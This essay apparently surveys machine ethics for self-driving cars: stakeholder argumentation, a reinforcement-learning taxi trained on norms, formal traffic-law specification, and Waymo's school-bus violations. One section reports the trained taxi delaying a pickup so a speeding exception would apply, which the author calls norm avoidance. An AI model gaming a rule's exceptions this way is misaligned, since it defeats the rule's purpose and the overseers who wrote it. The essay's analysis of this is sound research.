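The woman with the heavy suitcase is still waiting outside her hotel, beside a bicycle lane and a no-stopping sign. She, the company and the city want different things from the taxi. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a way for a machine to deal with such disagreements, and names it after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder, meaning a party whose norms or interests the machine must take into account, has an "avatar", a set of rules the stakeholder supplies in advance because the machine cannot consult real people each time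 it has to decide.

The rules yield arguments, which the system compares by formal argumentation. This method ignores most of what an argument says and records only which arguments attack which others. In its simplest version, a program repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers are all rejected.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.

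Suppose argument C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. A then has no attacker left, so the program accepts A too. C is said to reinstate A. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either one, both remain undecided.

The 2019 version settled remaining conflicts with a fixed ranking of values, such as legality above privacy. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, dropped the fixed ranking because stakeholders may never agree on one. Their system first checks whether the stakeholders' separate conclusions conflict at all. If they do, it tries three methods in turn. Suppose the passenger's avatar requires the taxi to stop in a loading bay and the city's avatar forbids it. The three stages could then work like this:

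1. The system puts all the arguments together and looks at how they attack one another. If the hotel is also a stakeholder and has a permit for the bay, its avatar may allow guests to board there. This permission defeats the city's ban, and the conflict is over.
2. If that fails, the system combines rules from different stakeholders into new arguments. The city's avatar may say that taxis can use the bay, and the company's avatar that a car on a paid trip counts as a taxi. Neither rule is enough alone, but together they permit the stop.
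3. If the conflict remains, the system applies rules of its own about who takes priority in which situation, for example the city when cyclists are approaching. A stakeholder cannot win at this stage merely by describing the situation in its own favour.

Combining the rules does not always resolve conflicts. The main example in the 2023 paper is a smart speaker that overhears a plan endangering many lives. At the second stage, the combined rules produced a new argument for obeying data protection law, which added to the conflicts without resolving any. Only the third stage gave an answer, which was to obey the law and report the threat, even though this compromised the user's privacy.

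Each stage can also greatly increase the number of combinations the system has to examine. Liao and colleagues therefore suggest that self-driving cars start with the simplest stage and continue until time runs out. The same taxi might then stop in a loading bay or drive past it depending on how busy its computer was, which would be hard to explain to a passenger or a court.

### A taxi next to a car park

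Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), supervised by van der Torre, avoids this problem by using the avatars only in training. The car learns by reinforcement, trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards. After each action, the avatars' arguments determine whether the car has violated a norm. The car gradually learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations to expect from each possible action.

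The thesis illustrates this with a taxi that has stopped on a city road at 16:23, during its working hours. A customer has asked it to stop. There is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free places. The two stakeholders are the taxi company and law enforcement, and these arguments concern the ban on stopping:

- Ban: stopping on the road is forbidden.
- Taxi: the vehicle is a taxi. The company supplies this argument, which attacks the ban because taxis may need to let people in and out.
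- Off duty: the taxi is not in service. This also comes from the company, and it attacks the taxi argument.
- Fast road: this is a high-speed road. Law enforcement supplies this argument, which attacks the taxi argument.
- Parking: there is a free parking place nearby. This also comes from law enforcement and attacks the taxi argument.

Because the taxi is in service and the road is not a fast one, "off duty" and "fast road" do not apply. No argument attacks "parking", so the program accepts it and rejects "taxi". This leaves the ban with no attackers, so it applies again. The car is standing on the road and has therefore committed one violation. If the car park were full, the program would accept "taxi" and reject the ban, and the stop would be lawful.

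A second norm forbids speeding. The company's avatar argues that the lack of traffic is an exception, but law enforcement replies that no exceptions apply in cities. The ban therefore stands too, though a stationary car does not violate it.

Once it has finished training, the taxi approaches a waiting customer in a similar place, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. It has learned these estimates:

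| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Stopping has the highest reward because the customer can get in at once, while the other actions make the customer wait until the taxi reaches the car park. The taxi chooses in lexicographic order, so it first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, which are driving at 30 and at 50. It then picks the one with the higher reward, driving at 50, and collects the customer at the car park.

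A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. With a penalty of f, stopping would be worth 100 − f and driving at 50 would be worth 60, so the taxi would stop illegally if f were less than 40. Alcaraz advises against such penalties because a large enough reward can always outweigh them. San Francisco's parking fines have the same weakness if an operator treats them as a business expense.

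Under a strict order, even a tiny chance of a violation outweighs any reward, so Alcaraz also offers a version with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, for example, an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 beats one with no violations and a reward of 10. The designer has to choose the tolerance carefully, because if it were 1 in the taxi example, all four actions would pass the first test and the taxi would stop illegally.

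### What the taxi learned

Alcaraz trained the system in a simulated town of 100 squares, each of them road, pavement or wall. The car had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a building, which earned 100 points. Each step cost one point, or half a point if the car drove fast. One passenger was waiting on the road and another at a parking place, where picking them up cost five extra points. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, and the last two had exceptions. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes of computing. The thesis tested four versions of the town:

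- In the basic version, the car scored 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It lost two because it could not tell exactly when morning would end and its service would begin, so it took a step back before picking up its passenger.
- In the second version, time cost nothing until the passenger was on board, and the pickup itself earned up to 50 points. The car reached the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation.
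- In the third, a simulated human sometimes imposed the speed limit even when an exception applied. The car learned to obey.
- In the fourth, a single square of pavement offered a shortcut. The strict car evidently kept to the road, although the thesis has the word "pavement" here. A car with a tolerance of one violation took the shortcut and earned more.

These results show that a car can learn norms together with their exceptions. However, the town was very simple, with no other traffic, and the designer supplied all the norms, facts and attacks between arguments. A real taxi would first have to detect that a car park had free places, and somebody would have to write down the arguments for thousands of situations.

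### Escaping a rule by creating an exception

In the second version, the car achieved a perfect score by making itself late so that it was allowed to speed. The speed limit in the simulated town lapsed if the car had a passenger in the evening, because it was then running late. Waiting before the pickup carried no penalty, so the car waited until evening and then drove fast without violating any norm.

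Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about an exception, or lets one arise, so that it can do what the rule was meant to prevent. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people apparently adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed to go out for walks. A taxi that has learned the rules about stopping could avoid them by choosing pickup points just over 40 metres from the nearest car park, where the taxi exception applies again. An operator could also do this deliberately, without the taxi learning anything, when it decides where its customers should wait.

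An agent can sometimes use an exception to a rule without avoiding the rule. In the thesis, this is acceptable if something outside the agent's control caused the exception and the agent has no other way to reach its goal. It can also be acceptable if the exception was an unavoidable result of pursuing another legitimate goal. A tram that stays longer than necessary at a stop so that it may later speed is avoiding the rule. If it waits because a crowd is boarding, the delay is justified, but it should make up the time by shortening a later stop if it can.

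To prevent avoidance, the car also learns how its actions affect the chance of an exception. It counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. When choosing an action, it first minimises violations, then tries not to benefit from exceptions it is responsible for, and only then considers its reward. Alcaraz tested three versions of this remedy on six small constructed cases. A car that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one case, while cars using the three versions did so in four, five and six.

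The most successful version needs a list of the agent's legitimate goals, which is easy to write for six small cases but much harder for a city. The test of responsibility is also very broad. A taxi that accepts a trip to a street without parking makes the stopping exception more likely to apply, but nobody would call this avoidance. Avoidance depends on why the taxi went there, which the estimates of reward and violations do not record.

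### Should the company have a vote?

Somebody has to decide who counts as a stakeholder in every such system. Liao and colleagues hold that everyone affected should have a say, and that giving one party sole control would favour that party's interests. But they do not explain who should draw up the list, and they take the rules for ranking stakeholders as given. In the thesis, the only parties are the taxi company and law enforcement, though Alcaraz says a designer could add the customer and the local administration. Without these additions, only law enforcement represents a cyclist in a blocked lane or a wheelchair user who needs the kerb, and only as far as it has considered their interests.

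The company's role is the most questionable. In the example, its avatar supplies the argument that taxis are exempt from the ban on stopping. Whether they are exempt is a question of law, which the company cannot settle by assertion. But in formal argumentation, any argument that nobody attacks is accepted. Suppose the company added the argument "a ticket costs less than a detour" and used it to attack the ban. The ban would be defeated unless whoever wrote the law enforcement avatar had included a counterargument.

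Giving the city priority over the company would not fix this. In the thesis, the ranking of stakeholders matters only when the arguments leave a norm undecided, which doesn't happen when an argument has no attackers. In Liao and colleagues' system, a permission outranks a contrary obligation no matter who supplies either, and ranking the stakeholders only reorders arguments of the same kind. So it seems a company could defeat the city's ban by adding a permission to stop, even if the city ranked first.

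Liao and colleagues choose not to put the law above the manufacturer's image in every case. One reason to agree is that lawmakers wrote the law for people, whom the authorities do not punish for every breach. A machine that enforced the law perfectly might be intolerable, and the paper gives the example of a device that reports every offence its owner commits. But this reasoning applies to reporting other people's offences, and does not justify a taxi company in committing its own.

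The law on human employees offers a better model. California's Labor Code requires employees to follow their employer's directions unless doing so is impossible, unlawful or unreasonably burdensome. If a taxi company told a human driver to wait in bus stops, the driver could refuse. A robot taxi cannot refuse its operator's instructions, so its designers have to build this limit into it. A simple way would be to require any argument that attacks a legal norm to have a legal source, such as a statute, a permit or a court decision.

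The company would still have plenty of influence. It could choose among lawful places to stop, set stricter rules than the law does, and supply facts such as whether the taxi is in service. Its stricter rules would have to be lawful, which Google's low top speed was not. The company should not have more influence just because it owns the software.

A disabled passenger's claim to be served has a legal source, so putting the law first need not leave her stranded. In 2021 the Justice Department sued Uber for charging waiting fees to disabled passengers who needed longer to board, and the company settled. If the woman outside the hotel cannot walk to the next legal space, refusing to stop where she is seems heartless, and it may also breach a legal duty to serve her. Where that duty conflicts with a ban on stopping, a public authority should decide which prevails and for how long a taxi may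 stop.

The public should also be able to read the resulting rules. Liao and colleagues want every stakeholder's norms to be open to scrutiny. Alcaraz instead sees an advantage in being able to remove the avatars after training, because this keeps the company's rules private, and suggests that investigators might need a warrant to see them. A company can reasonably keep its prices secret, but not its rules about when its cars may block a bicycle lane.

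If the woman can walk a little way, then before it arrives the taxi should offer her the nearest legal space and tell her how far it is. If no legal space is close enough, the best remedy is a new loading zone outside the hotel. Waymo already supports more loading zones on busy streets, and persuading the city to create them is a legitimate way for a company to influence where its cars may stop.

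## Whether the car needs an explicit model of law and ethics

Nearly every method described so far requires somebody to write the norms down as formulas, ranked rules or arguments. Tesla's cars instead learn from video of human driving, and their software need not contain any traffic rules. If a car can learn to drive lawfully this way, it is unclear why it would need written norms.

Prakken distinguishes three ways to make a car obey the law:

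- Regimentation: engineers design the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and verify this before it goes on the road. For example, they might make it impossible for the software to command a speed above the limit stored in its map.
- Reasoning: the car contains a model of the law and works out as it drives which manoeuvres are lawful.
- Training: the car learns from examples and practice, and engineers then test whether it drives lawfully.

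Regimentation gives the strongest guarantee, but only for situations engineers can describe in advance. A car capped at the speed limit on its map will still break a temporary limit that the map doesn't include. A reasoning car can handle new combinations of rules if it perceives the street correctly. A trained car copes best with situations nobody listed, but testing can only show that it obeyed the law in the cases tested. Training was already popular in 2016, when Google wrote that it gave its car basic capabilities and lots of practice instead of teaching it very specific things.

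### Prakken's argument for a formal specification

Prakken concludes that all three approaches need a formal specification of traffic law, even if it never runs inside the car. A reasoning car obviously needs one to reason with. For the other two, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody has to check the car's behaviour against the law, and check again when the law or the design changes.
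2. This requires an explicit statement of what the law demands. A set of test scenarios contains only an implicit one, which may be incomplete or too simple without anybody noticing.
3. A list of the relevant articles is not enough, because what the law demands in a given situation depends on how several rules rank against one another.
4. People can work through these rankings reliably only if the rules are in a formal language.
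5. So regimented and trained cars also need a formal specification.

Learned driving systems make checking more urgent. Prakken notes that Dutch traffic law seldom changes, but a learned system changes every time the company retrains it. Because the same parameters control many manoeuvres, training that improves one can make another worse. The certificate of compliance that California requires also covers learned systems.

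Tesla's approach challenges the claim that the check needs an explicit statement. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, argued in October 2025 that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples was a car that can avoid a large puddle by moving into the oncoming lane when it can see that the lane is clear. No traffic code specifies how large the puddle has to be, and a system trained on many drivers' behaviour may well judge this better than a programmer's formula.

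The argument is much weaker for a stop sign, where the law leaves no room for judgement. Many people roll through stop signs, and a car that imitates them will do the same. To prevent this, developers can select recordings of drivers who stopped, or penalise rolling during training. Either way, they first have to define a full stop, so the norm shapes the training instead of appearing in the code. An explicit rule can also break the law. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a programmed feature let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

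In December 2025 Waymo described another alternative, in which one large learned model underlies its driving software, the simulator that tests this software, and a "critic" that looks for poor driving. A learned critic could flag behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid, which a written list of rules cannot do. But a driver and a critic built on the same model may make the same mistakes. If the model mistakes a certain kind of school bus for an ordinary parked bus, the car may drive past it and the critic may not flag the error. A separately written rule, tested on scenes that people had labelled, would not share this error. Waymo's system also describes road users and lanes in a structured form that allows separate checks of a planned path, so it does not rely on learning alone.

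The point about rankings holds for any kind of car, as the Dutch rules on setting off from the kerb illustrate.

The weakest premise is that only a formal language makes the reasoning reliable. Driving examiners judge learners without one. Language models can now also judge a scene directly from a description and a traffic code, and the best models of 2026 reason far better than the small one that Jian and colleagues used to match Chinese provisions to scenes. An operator could use such a model to judge millions of recorded manoeuvres. Still, a formal rule gives the same verdict every time, takes almost no compute to apply, and lets a critic point to the line that is wrong. These are good reasons to formalise a precise rule, but not a vague term like "danger".

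Prakken's argument supports a formal specification of the precise part of traffic law, for use in design and testing. Whether the car should also consult that specification while driving is a separate question. Several research groups have explored it by building simulated cars that do.

### What the reasoning cars have shown

In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) built a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off passengers on a grid. They programmed it as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They then used model checking, in which a computer explores every state the program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds.

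Under the published property, when a collision is unavoidable, the taxi chooses a direction with an obstacle that would do little damage if there is one, and otherwise chooses moderate damage over high damage. The proof succeeded, but "damage" means damage to the taxi. A car with this property would hit a pedestrian instead of a wall if the pedestrian would dent it less. The simulated world had only static obstacles, so this case did not arise, but it shows that a proof of good behaviour depends on how the designers define "good".

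Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, gave a similar agent three rules from the UK Highway Code. Rule 170 requires drivers to watch for other road users at a junction and wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires them to stop at a stop sign, and rule 172 requires them to give way where signs or markings demand it. The junction was a grid of nine squares, in which signs, road users and gaps appeared at random. Alves, Dennis and Fisher verified 30 properties, 18 of a design with clocks and 12 of the program. Each check of the program took six to ten seconds.

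One of the program's properties is that the car never enters the junction while it believes a road user is in the square it has been watching. This property concerns the car's beliefs, so a car with a dirty camera could satisfy it and still hit a cyclist. The proof rules out one kind of error, in which the car registers the cyclist and enters anyway. That is useful, but the model leaves out speed, steering and collision avoidance, so errors in those skills could not arise.

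Two of the properties are meant to connect the car's conduct with particular rules. In simplified form, one of them is:

- if the car believes that there is a sign and that it has stopped, then it always has the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171

As printed, the formula has no "always" in front of the "if", so in temporal logic it applies only to the first moment of the run, when the car is still away from the junction and has not stopped. The "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the whole formula true whatever the car does later. The printed formula for rule 172 has a different error. It uses "and" where, according to the explanation beside it, there should be an "if", so read literally it requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment.

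The adviser that Collenette and colleagues built from the Highway Code leaves the decision to the car. They tested it with two simulated drivers, one that followed all the advice and one that followed only the items marked "must", which the law backs. Both obeyed traffic lights, but the second, which the researchers call "morally bankrupt", stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

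That turn was probably illegal as well as rude. The adviser can tell the driver that the car must show consideration for others and must not drive dangerously, but the driver had no way to apply those instructions. The specific "should" rules, such as leaving room for oncoming cars, had kept its driving considerate and safe. Much of what makes driving safe is therefore in the part of the Highway Code that is not itself law, and a car that modelled only the binding rules would drive badly. The adviser is fast enough for a real car, since one query took about a millisecond.

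*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) separates driving skill from norms more sharply. Its simulated cars can steer and avoid one another with the legal rules switched off. With the rules on, the cars query a logic program to check whether they may enter a junction. The researchers worked on the Highway Code's junction rules (170 to 183) in Logical English, so that people and machines can use the same text.

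The demonstration is small, with three roads and two junctions. An ordinary car and an ambulance both pass a red light, simulated cameras record both, and a second program then clears the ambulance. The system classes the ambulance's action as a violation with mitigating circumstances. But British regulations contain a written exception that allows an ambulance on an emergency call to pass a red light if it endangers nobody, so the action is not a violation.

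The separation is promising because a learned system could handle the driving. None of these four projects tested that combination, and all assume that the car's information about the street is correct.

### Testing the theory before the car uses it

The slips in the junction formulas are easy to make and hard to notice. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) offers a remedy in LogiKEy, a method for testing legal and ethical theories with a theorem prover. The user works in three layers, first choosing a deontic logic, then writing the theory in it, then adding concrete cases. The prover searches for contradictions and unwanted conclusions, and a companion program searches for a situation in which all the statements are true. If the tests fail, the user can change the theory or the logic.

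The legal example comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, must erase data that it has processed unlawfully, and must keep data that it has processed lawfully. In the example, the company has processed some data unlawfully. The case has the same structure as that of the taxi that blocks a pedestrian crossing and ought to switch on its hazard lights. In standard deontic logic, the prover found a contradiction within milliseconds and used it to prove that somebody ought to kill a person named Mary. With conditional obligations, both the contradiction and the duty to kill Mary disappeared.

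David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used the method to check a full philosophical argument, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's attempt to prove that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The prover confirmed the main steps and exposed some minor gaps. But it can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects a premise can still reject the conclusion. Benzmüller and colleagues mention autonomous cars as future work.

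LeSAC, the system by Yu and Lu that links each norm to a legal principle, would be a good first case. It uses formal argumentation on top of a deontic logic, and two parts of that logic deal with preferences between actions. As printed, they are:

- A6: if α is preferred to β, then O(α) → O(β)
- R2: if α is preferred to β and O(α) holds, then not-O(β)

In one example, the car has to hit either a tree or a street lamp, and the manufacturer prefers the tree. If the car ought to hit the tree, then by A6 it also ought to hit the lamp, but by R2 it is not the case that it ought to hit the lamp. This contradiction arises simply because the manufacturer prefers the tree.

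This is almost certainly a misprint. Yu and Lu explain that A6 gives the preferred action precedence when the other is obligatory, and in their example about the passenger and the dog they apply it in the opposite direction, as O(β) → O(α). With the arrow reversed, the contradiction arises only if the car ought to hit the lamp, so the system rejects that less preferred action, as intended, and the car hits the other object.

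Another rule, R1, has a problem that a reversed arrow cannot explain. It allows the step from O(α) and α → β to O(β). Suppose the car ought to stop at a red light but drives on. Because the car does not stop, "if the car stops, it sounds its horn" is true in classical logic, and R1 yields a duty to sound the horn. The same step works for any other action, including not sounding the horn, so a single breach makes everything obligatory. Standard deontic logic avoids this by allowing the step only when α → β is a truth of logic, and Yu and Lu may have meant the same. The problem does not appear in their examples because none contains a breached duty, but a theorem prover would find it as soon as somebody added one.

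### Explaining what the car did

As Prakken suggests, a log may be enough for a court that only has to establish what happened. A regulator also has to know why it happened, to judge whether a repair will work. Before a car goes on the road, an authority may ask why its designers thought a certain policy was lawful.

Yu and Lu designed LeSAC to address the designers' question. An explanation in LeSAC lists the norms that lead to a decision, the principles behind the most relevant norms, and the ranking of those principles. Yu and Lu also want explanations to include why the designers rejected the alternatives. They do not think statistics alone can win trust in a new technology.

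In Yu and Lu's longest example, a dog is standing in the road, braking hard would endanger the passenger, and the car could swerve into a tree or a lamp. The system decides that the car should hit the tree. Its explanation is that the passenger's safety outranks everything else, that an animal's life is worth more than property, and that the manufacturer prefers to damage the car rather than the lamp. Yu and Lu regard this last preference as the manufacturer's own choice, which it does not have to justify.

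Every step follows from the one before, but the example assumes that hard braking endangers a passenger and hitting a tree does not. On a real road, the reverse would nearly always be true. A critic can find such an assumption quickly in an explanation ordered by principle, but not in a table of crash statistics. The explanation does not show that the assumption is true, or that the car's software follows the policy.

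A log can record what the sensors received, which objects the software detected and which path it chose, but it may not show why the software chose that path. In a conventional program, engineers can often trace the choice to a line of code. A learned system computes the path from the detected objects using millions of numbers, none of which can be read as a reason. Alcaraz's trained taxi has a similar problem, because the stakeholders' arguments shape its training but it doesn't use them when choosing an action.

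Some newer systems produce reasons in words. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, described in a late 2025 paper, writes a short account of the relevant causes in the scene along with its planned path. According to the paper, further training made the account and the path 37% more consistent. This improvement also means that the two do not match automatically. A car might write that it is slowing for a cyclist when something else in the image was the cause. Engineers can test the account by removing the cyclist in simulation and checking whether the car still slows.

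### The school buses

The law on school buses is about as precise as traffic law gets. In Texas, a driver who meets or overtakes a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop before reaching it, unless the bus is on a separate roadway. Simplified, the rule has two parts:

- b1: stopped school bus ahead with its signals on ⇒ O(stop before reaching it)
- b2: car has stopped for the bus ⇒ F(drive on), until the bus moves off, its driver waves the car on, or the signals go off

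Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule on stopping for school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports about one incident. According to The Robot Report, the car in that incident failed to remain stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm out. Austin's school district then counted 19 illegal passes in the city since the start of the school year. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district described one car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district added that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended".

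Waymo announced a recall on 5 December (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 17 November (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). Another incident with an Austin school bus occurred on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after that repair. The NTSB is examining it along with similar earlier incidents and has not yet determined a probable cause.

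As with the closed freeway lanes, whether an explicit rule would have prevented these violations depends on whether perception or ranking failed. If the car failed to detect the signals, b1 would not have applied. This may have happened in the incident that prompted the investigation. Waymo said at the time that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. A more cautious rule would help here by requiring the car to assume that every stopped school bus has its signals on until the car can see clearly that they are off. The car would then sometimes wait needlessly beside parked buses.

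If the car detected the signals and passed anyway, an explicit rule could have stopped it, as long as the planner treated the rule as a strict limit and not as one factor to weigh against others. Waymo's cars have detected a hazard and responded wrongly in other situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might detect a flooded lane they possibly could not cross, and slow down without stopping.

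The public record does not show which error occurred with the buses. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports only that Waymo had identified a software issue that "contributed" to the incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* leaves the field for the cause blank, as do the reports on flooding and on freeway construction zones. The bus report states that the sensors for detecting vulnerable road users kept working as the cars passed, but detecting a child is different from detecting that a red light on a bus is flashing.

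The report compares the risk of driving past with that of "remaining stationary", which suggests that at least some cars had stopped and then set off again. Such a car obeys b1 but breaks b2, and it would have passed a test that checked only whether cars stop for school buses. The word "until" in the formal rule therefore matters as much as the duty to stop.

The recall also covers only software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November. If earlier versions did not have the defect, an update introduced it as the school year was beginning. Prakken's argument is strongest in this situation. If b1 and b2 had been formalised, Waymo could have checked every new release against recorded and simulated encounters with school buses, without having to run the rule in the car or decide afresh each time what counts as a violation. People would have had to label when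 the signals were on, because a test that relied on the car's own perception would miss the same lights the car missed.

The January incident may have had yet another cause. The car reportedly asked a remote worker whether the bus was a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no. If so, the car had recognised that the question mattered, and neither more training nor rule b2 would have helped, because the false answer ended the prohibition. The car needed a rule for handling conflicting evidence. If a remote worker says no but the car's own cameras still show what may be a flashing red light, the car should wait until the two agree or the bus drives away.
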